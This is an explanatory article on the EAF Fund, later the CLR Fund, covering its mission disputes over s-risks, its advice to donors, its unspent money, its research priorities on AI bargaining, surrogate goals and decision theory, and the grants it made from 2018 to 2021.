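# The EAF Fund and CLR Fund: published grantmaking priorities, 2018–2022

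## What the fund was for and what it told donors

The EAF Fund is a small charitable fund that pays for research on preventing suffering on an enormous scale, above all suffering that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) launched it in November 2018. Since 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group in London, has run it as the CLR Fund. Both organisations belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time.

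An *s-risk* is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Commenters on the launch announcement disputed the exact definition, and CLR later changed it. *Suffering-focused ethics* covers moral views that give preventing suffering special or overriding weight. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the long-term future should weigh heavily in what people do now. *Transformative AI* means AI powerful enough to change civilisation about as much as the industrial revolution did.

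The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was a group of non-profits that aimed to reduce suffering, and the Foundational Research Institute was its research arm. In March 2020, EAF combined its s-risk work with the institute's under the name CLR. CLR became an independent charity in late 2021, though EAF kept paying out some of the fund's grants until late 2024. EAF now describes itself as no longer active as of 2025 and directs visitors to CLR.

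The EAF Fund and the CLR Fund are the same fund. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our plans for 2020* (2019) contains EAF's plans from December 2019, before the fund was renamed. The version on CLR's website uses "CLR Fund" where the original had "EAF Fund".

### The mission and the dispute over "worst case"

The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Launching the EAF Fund* originally gave the fund's mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks) from artificial intelligence". One commenter objected to equating worst-case risks with s-risks. Under the explanation of s-risks current at the time, an event leading to a future with $10^{35}$ happy individuals and $10^{25}$ unhappy ones, a ratio of ten billion to one, would count as an s-risk. The commenter thought this future would be "a pretty amazing outcome" and could not see why anyone would want to prevent it.

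EAF had also promised to favour approaches to AI safety that would fail in "comparatively benign" ways. If a mostly happy future is a worst case, then an AI failure that kills everyone might count as comparatively benign. So the commenter asked outright whether the fund's ethics ranked human extinction above a future with $10^{25}$ unhappy minds and vastly more happy ones.

A fund manager answered no. The manager did personally hold that view, while a colleague, Jonas Vollmer, would have agreed with the commenter that the mostly happy future was far better. But the view would not affect grants, because the managers wanted to avoid anything mildly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. This policy of cooperation between moral views protected donors who disagreed with the manager's values.

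Another commenter in the thread thought the $10^{25}$ unhappy people still sounded like an s-risk, even in a universe that was good overall. Someone on the fund's side replied that the way one prevents such suffering matters a great deal. Nearly every value system would welcome a targeted fix that removes the suffering and keeps the happiness, but few would welcome preventing the whole future. The respondent admitted that people have only crude ways to affect the far future. They also thought that shifting probability from s-risks towards extinction was sometimes justified, but only for uncontroversially terrible futures or those that contain most of what suffering-focused views regard as bad. A future with ten billion happy people for each unhappy one probably did not qualify. This answers the commenter's example fairly well but leaves open such a shift in other cases.

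EAF edited the mission to say that the fund would try to improve the long-term future by supporting work against "the worst s-risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Under this wording, the worst cases are a subset of s-risks, so the mostly happy future can be an s-risk and still fall outside the fund's purpose. The managers expected the distinction to matter because they suspected that s-risks are heavy-tailed, with a few per cent of scenarios containing most of the expected suffering. In July 2019, however, the Effective Altruism Foundation's *First application round of the EAF Fund* (2019) left out the word "worst" and gave the mission as reducing s-risks from advanced AI.

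Later in the same thread, CLR redefined s-risks as risks of events that "bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Here "significant" means significant relative to expected future suffering, and that expectation includes only suffering that people can influence.

A commenter soon found a problem with one natural reading of this, on which an event is an s-risk if its happening would push expected suffering well above the present expectation. Suppose a terrible event is 99.9999999% certain. The present expectation already includes it, so its happening adds almost nothing, and it fails to count. A little algebra bears this out. Let $p$ be the event's probability, $S_1$ the suffering to expect if it happens and $S_0$ the suffering to expect if it doesn't. The present expectation is

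$$X = pS_1 + (1-p)S_0,$$

which gives $S_1 - X = (1-p)(S_1 - S_0)$. At the commenter's probability the factor $(1-p)$ is one in a billion, so even a gigantic difference between the two outcomes all but vanishes.

The commenter's repair was to compare the whole difference, $S_1 - S_0$, with $X$. Alternatively, one could compare the suffering an event would cause with the suffering expected from everything else. Either way, the near-certain catastrophe counts again, but one event's status can still depend on the probability of an unrelated event. Suppose event A would cause 100 units of suffering and has an even chance of happening, while event B would cause 10,000 and has a one in a thousand chance. Expected suffering is then about 60 units, less than A would cause. If B's chance rises to one half, expected suffering passes 5,000, and A's 100 units are only about 2% of that. A may then no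 longer be an s-risk, though nothing about it has changed. This is a strange property for a definition, but arguably tolerable for a grantmaker, since a fund should care less about a threat when others are much bigger.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* gave donors a plainer account, describing the worst s-risks as scenarios that lock "a significant fraction of future sentient beings" into intense misery. The example that started the argument, one being in ten billion, falls outside this description because that is hardly a significant fraction.

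### Who should give, and how

EAF's advice to donors in 2018 was mostly a list of beliefs that a donor to the fund should hold: that longtermism, broadly construed, ought to guide their decisions, and that there is a significant chance AI will profoundly shape the long-term future.

Those beliefs alone weren't a reason to choose this fund over the EA Long-Term Future Fund, which made grants for a wider range of work on the long-term future. To prefer this fund, a donor also needed a particular interest in the *quality* of the long-term future and in s-risks from AI. EAF gave several possible reasons for that interest: a strong moral focus on suffering, pessimism about how the future will go, or a belief that too few people were working on s-risks. Any one of these was enough, so a donor could reject suffering-focused ethics and still have a reason to give. Finally, the donor had to trust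 the judgement of the fund managers or of EAF.

It was less clear how much the fund would differ in practice from the Long-Term Future Fund. When a commenter pointed out that the launch post's research areas (decision theory, AI alignment and AI governance among them) would matter for AI risk generally, Vollmer agreed. He expected research on s-risks to have other benefits, for instance by making mutually beneficial trade between AI systems more likely. He also advised the Long-Term Future Fund and hoped to coordinate the two.

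Donors in Germany, Switzerland and the Netherlands could give through EAF, and those in the United States and the United Kingdom through EA Funds, the platform that hosted the Long-Term Future Fund. Until 29 December 2018, a matching campaign would double donations. The campaign still used an earlier name, "REG Fund", after Raising for Effective Giving, EAF's project for raising money from professional poker players.

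Another commenter also disliked the new name, because nobody unfamiliar with EAF could tell from it what the fund did, and thought "Suffering reduction fund" or "suffering risk fund" would be clearer. The reply was that a name must be short and memorable, and that the team had seriously considered "S-risk Fund". They decided against it because it would make it harder to raise money from people who knew less about effective altruism, such as poker players, while people who understood s-risks would already know that EAF worked on them.

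The commenter thought this made matters worse. They asked why people who don't grasp a fund's basic goal should choose it over another, and suggested that such donors might be giving because they knew the fundraisers. EAF's side answered that they always told donors the fund was about reducing suffering in the long-term future. They added that the Long-Term Future Fund also rested partly on an argument its donors might not understand or accept, the "astronomical waste" argument that humanity loses an immense number of good lives if it fails to spread into space. In their view, deceiving donors would be wrong, but where donors had no informed opinion, for example on population ethics, a fund could fill in the details with a plausible view held by a significant part of the community.

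This last step looks weaker than the rest, because the people arguing over the mission had split on population ethics, which concerns the value of creating happy or unhappy lives. A poker player who had stated no opinion on it might well find they had one after hearing about the future with $10^{35}$ happy people. The commenter added that fund managers competing for donations have some incentive not to inform donors fully, but said this was not an accusation against EAF. By the end of the exchange, EAF was open to changing the fund's name if a good alternative turned up. In 2020 the fund was renamed, again after the organisation running it.

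### Money the fund could not spend

On 27 November 2018 the fund held $68,638, and EAF expected to be able to allocate between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year. By the end of July 2019 about $800,000 was available for grants, but the first application round produced only six grants totaling $221,306, a little over half the $400,000 minimum EAF had expected to allocate. In mid-December 2019 the fund still held about $600,000.

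In *Our plans for 2019*, Torges and Vollmer (2018) promised that EAF would hire a dedicated grantmaking researcher to help find promising projects. A year later, EAF reported that it had not filled the post of research analyst for grantmaking, and gave this as part of the reason for the unspent money. It had made two job offers, one for that post and one for an operations analyst. One candidate declined, and the other appointment did not work out in its first few months. EAF concluded that it should perhaps have hired more slowly and understood the roles better first.

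The vacancy was only part of the reason. Another may have been a shortage of opportunities. In the 2018 plans, Torges and Vollmer were uncertain how many existed outside EAF for the kind of work they wanted to see. An analyst can find applicants whom busy managers would miss, but can't do much about a field with very few researchers.

In December 2019 EAF reversed its advice and told donors interested in the fund to support EAF instead, because the fund had "a limited capacity to absorb further funding". The beliefs EAF now wanted from its own donors were close to those of the year before, but included a numerical example. Donors should care about the long-term future, have at least one of the reasons for prioritising s-risks, and have significant confidence in EAF's strategy, which might mean, for example, putting the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 5–10% or more. EAF pointed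 everyone else to EA Funds or to the donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and a random draw decides who directs all of it.

EAF stood to gain from this advice, since the same document was an appeal for at least $185,000 for EAF itself. Still, the advice looks right. The fund was holding almost three times what its first round had paid out, and another gift would probably have just added to that balance. Money given to EAF was also more flexible, because Torges and Vollmer had written in 2018 that if EAF's reserves grew beyond 24 months of spending, they would very strongly consider passing the surplus to the fund.

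According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, the fund held $576,879 on 30 November 2020, none of which CLR could use for its own operations. CLR was then trying to raise $550,000 to bring its own reserves up to twelve months. It later planned for the fund's income and grants to be closer to equal. Its *Budget* for 2022, which covers its UK charity, allowed for £160,000 in restricted income for the fund and £150,000 in grants.

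### What donors find now

The pitch to donors on the fund's current page, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund*, is much shorter, with no list of beliefs or comparison with other funds. CLR says that it pools donations and that the fund's managers give the money to whoever they judge will do most to reduce s-risks, particularly from advanced AI. The main selling point is that the fund can make grants that private donors would find hard to make, such as grants to individuals. Donors give by emailing CLR. The fund makes no grants to CLR or its affiliated projects because of the conflict of interest, so anyone who wants to support CLR's own research has to donate to it separately.

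There is little independent advice about the fund. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to effective charities, describes the fund as working in a high-impact area with a reasonably promising approach, but has no further information about its cost-effectiveness. This doesn't imply a negative evaluation, since Giving What We Can relies on outside evaluators and does not assess individual charities itself. The description may also be out of date, because the grant recipients it lists as recent all got their money in 2022.

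CLR's caution about publishing makes the fund even harder for outsiders to judge. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2021) explains that staff consider it potentially harmful to draw attention to s-risks, and that much of their research therefore stays unpublished. Staff thought the fund's grants had led to "some meaningful publications and activities", as far as they could tell at that stage. Donors therefore still have to rely on the last of the 2018 conditions, trust in the people making the decisions.

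In 2026 EA Funds announced that the Long-Term Future Fund, the alternative with which EAF compared its own fund in 2018, was also closing. It had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will mainly support technical AI safety and AI governance. EA Funds will also consider work on flourishing futures and on whether digital minds can be sentient, but it expects such grants to be a small minority and does not mention s-risks in its announcement.

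## The research the fund asked for in 2018 and 2019

When it launched the fund in 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation sorted the research it wanted into two tiers. The fund would probably make its grants in the four first-tier areas, with "some chance" of grants in the second tier.

The first area was decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. If several powerful AI systems exist at once, how they make decisions may partly determine whether they cooperate, and EAF thought conflict between them could plausibly cause enormous harm. The next area was AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, together with "fail-safe" designs, which EAF favoured because some failures are much worse than others. EAF included macrostrategy, research on which broad aims matter most for the long-term future, because its findings might change the fund's own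 priorities. It also asked for work on AI governance, reasoning that norms and rules would shape how people develop AI and that cooperative, cautious norms among researchers might prevent bad outcomes.

The second-tier priorities were the theory and history of conflict, which might yield lessons that apply to AI systems, and moral circle expansion, the attempt to win moral consideration for all sentient beings. EAF called moral circle expansion a "fairly broad lever" for improving the long-term future.

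Vollmer acknowledged that none of these areas was specific to s-risks. The fund was most interested in researchers with s-risk questions within them, but might also support established groups, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, if they could use more money. Applicants could learn from the 2018 list which subjects were welcome, but not much about which questions.

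The EAF Fund's first call for applications, in 2019, was far more specific. It listed seven research topics, the first five about threats, bargaining or cooperation between agents. Macrostrategy and moral circle expansion were not among the seven, although the call referred applicants to the 2018 list.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of what the agent really values. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 in unpublished work at what is now CLR, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post.

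Suppose a threatener demands 10 units from a target and can inflict a loss of 100 if the target refuses. The target has left the decision to an AI, which it built to also treat the destruction of a worthless token as a loss of 100.

| What happens | Loss as the AI counts it | Real loss to the target |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives in | 10 | 10 |
| The AI refuses and the threatener carries out the original threat | 100 | 100 |
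| The AI refuses and the threatener destroys the token | 100 | 0 |

If the AI believes that the threatener will follow through with probability $p$, it counts refusal as an expected loss of $100p$. It therefore gives in whenever $p$ is above 10%, whichever threat it faces, and the target's bargaining position is unchanged. The token makes a difference when bargaining fails. If the AI gives in to nine threats out of ten and the threatener always follows through on the tenth, the target's average loss per threat is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 100 = 19$ units without the token, but only 9 with it. The threatener collects 9 units on average either way. A surrogate goal therefore removes the damage from threats that are carried out, but does not stop extortion. Removing that damage was the important part for the fund, because it might be suffering on an enormous scale.

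Getting the threatener to switch is harder than the table suggests. Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, set out several conditions:

- **The threatener must believe in the goal.** An agent that already has a surrogate goal has a reason to hide it, because news of the goal invites threats. Baumann thought it would be easier to announce the change before making it, and that advanced AI systems might be able to check each other's goals by simulation.
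- **Threats must stay about as attractive as before.** If the token is much easier to attack than the real goal, the target will face more threats. If it is harder to attack, the threatener may stick to the original threat, or punish the target for trying the trick.
- **The goal must not get in the way of ordinary life.** An AI that hates losing the token might waste resources guarding it. Baumann's own example was preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across, which almost never comes up unless somebody is making a threat.
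- **One act must not hit both goals.** "Prevent murder" would be a bad surrogate for someone afraid of being killed.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gave the threatener a small incentive to switch to threatening the surrogate goal, because it loses 2 units by carrying out a threat against the real goal and 1.9 against the surrogate. He also noticed that the reasoning can repeat. An agent with one surrogate goal may want a second to protect the first, and if each must be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, the agent could end up giving away much more than it would have with one.

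### Objections and later results

Another objection can be drawn from the table. Once threats have moved to the token, the target loses 10 when its AI gives in and nothing when it refuses, so the target would be better off with an AI that always refuses. A threatener who foresees this will go back to the original threat and face a more stubborn AI, which may make the loss of 100 *more* likely. Stubborn systems will spread without anyone planning it if the owners of slightly more stubborn systems do slightly better.

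The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)'s *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* lists a 2021 article by Vojta Kovařík on objections of this sort among the main texts on the idea. In its 2026 research agenda on the subject, CLR compares the problem to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. One remedy is for an agent to make the same demands it would have made if it had known that the other side would not take part in the scheme. CLR calls this "foreknowledge independence" and has not settled whether it is necessary. A weaker condition requires only that the agent's demands do not depend on whether the other side takes part. An agent that demands 60% of a prize whether or not the other side takes part meets the weaker condition, but it fails the stronger one if it would have demanded only 50% had it known the other side would stay out.

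Either condition is easier to meet in a single isolated negotiation than over a long period. Oesterheld himself has pointed out that someone who plans to use surrogate goals in 20 years may make many decisions differently in the meantime, including how to train their AI. The objection therefore seems to limit where surrogate goals will work rather than rule them out.

The formal theory, set out in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021), starts from a broader idea, illustrated by two countries that both want a desert with oil under it. Each leaves the decision to a commission it trusts. If both commissions send an army to claim the desert, there is a devastating war. The countries can instead agree to instruct their commissions to bargain without armies, but to dislike a clash of unarmed claims as much as they would have disliked the war. The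 new game has the same structure as the old one, so the commissions should play it the same way, with a harmless stand-off wherever they would have fought a war.

Let $\Gamma$ be the original game, $\Gamma^s$ the modified one, $\Pi$ the outcome that the representatives reach, and $\mathbf{u}$ the payoffs to the original players. The modified game is a *safe Pareto improvement* if

$$\mathbf{u}(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \geq \mathbf{u}(\Pi(\Gamma))$$

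for every player with certainty. The improvement is "safe" because nobody has to guess how the representatives will play. Oesterheld and Conitzer need only two assumptions about them: they ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, deciding whether a game has such an improvement is NP-complete, which means that no one knows a method that is fast for all large games. It becomes tractable if the players can construct new options with any payoffs that were feasible in the original game.

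The guarantee compares the new instructions only with the default ones, so a player might still prefer some third strategy. Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues address this problem in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Their agents first bargain as they otherwise would. If the result is wasteful, they propose outcomes that are better for everyone, and take one if their proposals match. Under certain conditions, each agent prefers to join such a scheme and does no worse than if it had conceded everything to the other. These conditions are fairly demanding. For instance, agents must be able to verify what the others would have done in response to different commitments, and must not expect agents who stay out of the scheme to bargain harder against those who join.

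Two papers move the idea closer to practice. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let players destroy some of their own payoff or transfer it to others, and their methods substantially outperformed earlier ones in experiments. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money, and checked whether a model was equally likely to give in to either. Instructions alone worked badly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best, followed closely by a three-step method in which the model detects a surrogate threat, rewrites it as an ordinary one, and answers the rewritten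 version in a fresh context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. In situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behaviour by at most about 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now long out of date, and they could choose only whether to give in. The experiments tested only the target's side, so it is still an open question whether a threatener would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to threatening it.

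### Programs that read each other

The second topic in the call was program games, in which each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. The prisoner's dilemma shows why this might help. With Clifton's payoffs, two players who cooperate lose 1 each, and two who defect lose 2 each. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other loses 3. Whatever the other player does, a player loses 1 less by defecting, so in a single round both defect and are worse off than if they had cooperated.

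Each player could instead submit a program that chooses the move. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a program that compares the two programs' source code, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and lose 1. If only one does, the other player faces a defector and loses at least 2. Neither can gain by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and have no reason to trust each other.

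As it stands, the program is very brittle, because a single stray character in one copy makes both players defect. The fund also described a "credibility gap" between a program's output and what the agent actually does. Clifton illustrated it with two robots that play the dilemma by pressing buttons at the same moment. Each can read the other's code and see that the output is "cooperate", but neither can be sure that this output determines which button the other robot presses. He suggested that zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim without revealing anything else, might help. The fund wanted to know when agents could close the gap, because otherwise program games would do little to reduce the losses from failed bargaining between real AI systems.

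### Bargaining with people and binding commitments

The fund also wanted research on how people bargain with AI, which it considered almost entirely unexplored. Game theory often predicts human behaviour badly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A purely self-interested player would accept any positive amount, yet people typically reject unfair offers, which has the same structure as carrying out a threat that also harms the person who made it. If people supervise powerful AI systems, or if the systems learn by imitating people, this tendency could determine whether a dispute ends in disaster. The fund hoped that understanding this tendency better would help designers write safer rules for the people involved.

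The fund also asked for research on a separate topic, technology that makes commitments credible. In a one-off encounter, a threatener gains nothing by carrying out a threat that would hurt both sides once the target has refused, so a target who realizes this can ignore the threat. But if the threatener can bind itself in advance, for instance with a program it cannot alter, the threat becomes credible. The target may also be able to bind itself never to give in. If both bind themselves without knowing that the other has done so, the threatener will carry out the threat.

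It is unclear whether better commitment technology is good on balance. Enforceable contracts seem to have made much trade possible, but as Clifton notes, the law does not usually let people commit to a threat by agreeing to be jailed if they fail to carry it out. Transparency can also help or hurt. It may let a country catch a rival building a doomsday device, but in the game of chicken it gives a driver more reason to throw out the steering wheel, because the other driver can see it. The fund asked for work on how particular technologies would change such situations, and its examples included cryptography and ransomware.

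### Newcomb's problem and acausal trade

In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two boxes. A clear box holds $1,000. A closed box holds $1 million if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes. Should the player take only the closed box or both?

*Causal decision theory* counts only what a choice causes. Taking both boxes can't change what is already in the closed one, so the player gets $1,000 more by taking both, whatever the closed box contains. *Evidential decision theory* treats the choice as evidence about the contents. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, a player who takes only the closed box can expect $0.99 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 = \$990{,}000$, while one who takes both can expect $0.01 \times \$1{,}000{,}000 + \$1{,}000 = \$11{,}000$. Evidential decision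 theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box.

The same disagreement arises in the prisoner's dilemma when the players resemble each other, as two AI systems running nearly the same code would. If each makes the same choice as the other with probability $s$, then on the evidential view a cooperator can expect to lose $s + 3(1-s) = 3 - 2s$ and a defector $2s$, so cooperation is better whenever $s$ is above three quarters. Causal decision theory recommends defection even against an exact copy. Designers may unintentionally influence which theory an AI follows. Clifton cites Oesterheld's result that, when an AI tries to maximise its overseer's approval, the decision theory implicit in its choices depends on how the AI and the overseer calculate expected value. The fund therefore thought this abstract dispute might affect whether AI systems fight. It had not concluded that evidential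 decision theory is safer, and Clifton left open whether any choice of theory reliably leads to cooperation.

In acausal trade, two agents who can never communicate might each do something for the other's benefit because each sees its own choice as evidence about the other's. In the most ambitious version, the agents are in different parts of a multiverse. The fund had already supported Daniel Kokotajlo's doctoral work on the subject. It saw possible gains but also dangers, including s-risks, because agents who can trade by reasoning about each other can presumably make threats that way too. It asked for formal models of acausal bargaining, and for research on the physical and computational limits of the simulations that some kinds of acausal interaction would require. The research on limits could be especially useful, because some of the dangers disappear if such simulations are infeasible.

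The stakes are hard to assess, partly because they depend on which decision theory is right. In its review of 2019, the Center on Long-Term Risk listed a working paper on this question, *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by William MacAskill and colleagues. They argue that altruists may have reason to follow an acausal theory even if they think it is probably false. If the theory is true, an altruist's choices are correlated with those of many similar agents, which greatly multiplies the good at stake.

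The last two topics in the call were less developed. Research on the foundations of rational agency would study agents that, like any real AI, have limited computing power and are part of the world they reason about. Existing theories mostly assume both facts away. The fund hoped this work would clarify how advanced AI might develop and where design changes could reduce s-risks. On AI policy and strategy, it advised most applicants not to focus on s-risks, because the field was still too young, though it would be especially excited about applicants who knew the s-risk research. It gave no further guidance on what it was likely to fund in this area.

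### The research agenda

The fund had promised applicants a fuller research agenda by the end of 2019. The Effective Altruism Foundation described the agenda in its December plans, and CLR dates the published version to January 2020 on its website. Jesse Clifton, then a doctoral student in statistics, was the main author.

According to the preface, s-risks might arise from malevolence, accidents or conflict, and those from conflict are "among the most important, tractable, and neglected". In particular, threats against altruistic values by powerful AI systems, or by people with AI assistance, may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The preface cites the Cold War in support. The Cold War shows that strategic threats can endanger a civilisation, but it is weaker evidence that conflict deserves priority over accidents or malevolence, and the plans contain no estimate comparing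 the three.

Clifton starts by asking why rational agents would ever fight, given that fighting is wasteful. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth $d$ to each, the first would win a war with probability $p$, and each would suffer losses of $c$ from fighting. Their expected payoffs from war are $pd - c$ and $(1-p)d - c$. If they agree on $p$, they could instead let a simulated war decide who gets the territory, which raises their expected payoffs to $pd$ and $(1-p)d$. With a territory worth 100, a 60% chance of victory for the first country and losses of 20 each, they can expect 60 and 40 instead of 40 and 20. So the countries' inability to divide the territory isn't enough to explain a war. The more plausible explanations are that they can't trust each other to honour a settlement, or that each has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it.

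Much of the agenda follows from these two problems. One part covers credibility, including program games, and another covers peaceful bargaining, including surrogate goals. The rest covers strategy and governance, experiments on cooperation using current machine learning methods, AI systems with people in the loop, and the foundations of rational agency. Clifton also warned that the research could backfire, because a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more common and more effective.

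EAF listed other topics that it considered "very important" but that did not fit the agenda's scope:

- macrostrategy related to s-risks, and nontechnical work on strategic threats;
- hatred, sadism and other kinds of malevolence;
- whether and how to advocate rights for sentient digital minds, and how to govern such minds;
- risks from genetic enhancement, especially while transformative AI is under development;
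- "near misses", in which an AI's goals come close to human values but get something badly wrong;
- foundational questions in ethics, and whether artificial consciousness is possible and matters morally;
- other areas such as great power conflict and space governance.

These additions made the list broad enough to cover most research someone might connect with s-risks. EAF called the list a menu for researchers to choose from, and expected their ideas and motivation to determine much of what it published and funded.

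## How grants were chosen and what was funded

### Applications and decisions

Charities, universities and individuals could all apply to the EAF Fund, but EAF expected to support mostly individual researchers and small groups. The first open round closed on 12 August 2019. Besides research in its priority areas, the fund offered to pay for "capacity-building", such as workshops, scholarships and self-study, where it cared more about attracting very able people than about enlarging the s-risk community. It gave the example of an applicant who already knew EAF's research and wanted a degree relevant to AI governance, and it later funded someone who fit that description almost exactly.

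Anyone could apply to the round, though the fund thought this would mostly be worthwhile for people who already knew its work. Applicants who were unsure could email a short description of their project for feedback before writing a full application. The fund planned another round before the end of 2019 and later switched to accepting applications at any time.

Three managers made grant decisions by simple majority. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) chose them because they knew the fund's mission, had time for the work and had relevant research expertise. Lukas Gloor was responsible for setting priorities at EAF and had helped coin the term "s-risk". Brian Tomasik had helped found the Foundational Research Institute and had written at length about ethics, AI and the long-term future from a suffering-focused perspective. Jonas Vollmer was EAF's co-executive director.

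EAF also explained that it had no panel of professors because, given the state of academic research on s-risks, it thought it "impossible" to find senior scholars who could judge a proposal by its expected impact. A professor of decision theory could judge whether a proposal was good decision theory, but the managers also had to judge whether the results would make astronomical suffering less likely, and no academic field taught people to do that. They therefore planned to consult outside experts only where the experts' knowledge would help. This was reasonable, but it left nobody outside EAF's circle in a position to correct the managers on the most important question, whether a grant would reduce s-risks.

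All three managers were replaced in 2021, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*. Emery Cooper, a CLR researcher, replaced Gloor, and Stefan Torges, also on CLR's staff, replaced Vollmer. Tobias Baumann, who had coined the term "surrogate goals", replaced Tomasik, and Chi Nguyen joined as a fourth manager. Only Tomasik and Vollmer are listed as managers for a grant paid in May 2021, and Tomasik is still listed for one paid on 23 December, perhaps because the fund lists payment dates rather than decision dates. By January 2023 Nguyen had left, leaving three managers.

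### What persuaded the managers

The fund published its reasoning for every grant it first paid between 2018 and 2021, often including its doubts. The largest grant of the first round, £66,000 ($81,503), went to Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at Cambridge. It released him from teaching for a year so that he could research evidential decision theory and write a book about it. The managers hoped this would help establish non-causal decision theories in academic philosophy and eventually be useful in AI safety, but they were unsure it would ever become applicable. They considered Ahmed "exceptionally well-suited" to the work, and they also wanted experience of making grants to academics.

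In November 2018, the fund made its first grant to buy out a researcher's teaching time, giving Daniel Kokotajlo $27,450 for his doctoral work on acausal trade. The managers expected the grant to double the hours he could spend on research, in an area where only a handful of people had done scholarly work.

Nisan Stiennon's 2021 grant of $81,000 was closer to the research agenda. It let him spend a year studying what it means for agents to cooperate, instead of working in industry. CLR wanted AI systems that try to cooperate and that succeed whenever the other system is also trying. But "trying to cooperate" is hard to define. If one agent insists on an equal split and another on a split according to need, the negotiation may fail even though each sincerely believes it is cooperating. Stiennon proposed to make the concept precise by proving theorems about program games. The managers relied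 on his CV, one reference and his conversation with a CLR staff member. They weren't sure his mathematical methods were the right ones.

They disagreed more seriously about the fund's largest grant, $251,060 to the University of Michigan for two years of work under the computer scientist Michael Wellman. His method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, is for situations too complicated to write down as a game and solve. The researcher instead derives the game from a procedural description of the situation, such as a simulation (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, 2024). In a simple case, the researcher runs the simulation with different combinations of strategies, records how well each player does, and analyses the resulting table of payoffs as a game. The method has been used to study auctions, financial markets and cyber-security.

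The Michigan project was to extend this method and apply it to AI systems that bargain. The managers thought its publications might draw attention to bargaining problems among researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where several AI systems learn by trial and error in a shared environment. They also thought others might use the project's training environments and ready-made algorithms. Not all of the managers thought this line of research had much merit, but they concluded that it was "a bet worth taking", in part because Wellman had a strong academic record and seemed to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. As evidence of the latter, they cited his affiliation with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, past funding from the Future of Life Institute and a talk at a Machine Intelligence Research Institute workshop.

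Samuel Martin received £60,000 ($78,165) in three instalments for fifteen months of research. He was to work out which catastrophes the research programmes on multi-agent safety were meant to prevent, and what success would look like. The topic fell under cooperative AI, which is research on making AI systems able and inclined to cooperate. The managers were happy with both the topic and Martin's background in multi-agent reinforcement learning.

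### Grants made despite doubts about the project

The managers sometimes liked applicants much more than their plans. In the first round, Miles Tidmarsh, Vasily Kuznetsov, Paolo Bova and Jonas Emanuel Müller asked for $75,000 to model how competitors racing to build AI might come to cooperate. They wanted to use agent-based modelling, which simulates how many individual actors interact. The managers consulted advisers inside and outside the organisation, many of whom liked the general direction. One person who looked at the project in more detail was tentatively negative about it and thought the team needed more research experience. Another doubted that such models could yet provide useful insights into AI races. The managers noticed that the team often asked for criticism but seemed to use it less than other grantees did.

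The fund managers gave the team $20,000 anyway, as an investment in the applicants' careers and learning, and encouraged them to consider other projects. Müller's commitment to effective altruism and his awareness of how research can cause accidental harm counted in the team's favour. It also helped that some managers took seriously the possibility that their pessimism was mistaken.

Jaime Sevilla's grant of £10,000 ($12,147) is an even clearer case. He proposed a model of when actions are time-sensitive, partly to refine the argument that preventing extinction keeps humanity's options open. The managers thought the work was unlikely to produce significant new insights, did not consider it a priority for reducing s-risks, and did not expect Sevilla to make s-risks his main subject. But a draft paper he was co-writing on quantum computing and AI alignment had impressed them, and they might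 have turned him down without it. Riley Harris, a master's student in economics, got $5,000 for summer schools and conferences, although one manager was unsure he could get up to speed on s-risks quickly or produce outstanding original research.

The Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies the welfare of wild animals, received $39,200 to develop a longtermist approach to its subject. The managers said this research did not contribute to the fund's main priorities. They found the longtermist part of the proposal underdeveloped and some of the charity's expectations too optimistic. They still funded it because they thought the work might increase concern for preventing suffering, and they wanted to know how tractable and lasting such interventions could be. They said they approved it partly because they had a lot of money available.

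The managers seem to have left money unspent because they received few strong applications, rather than because their standards were very high. If their standards had been that high, they would probably have turned down several of these applications.

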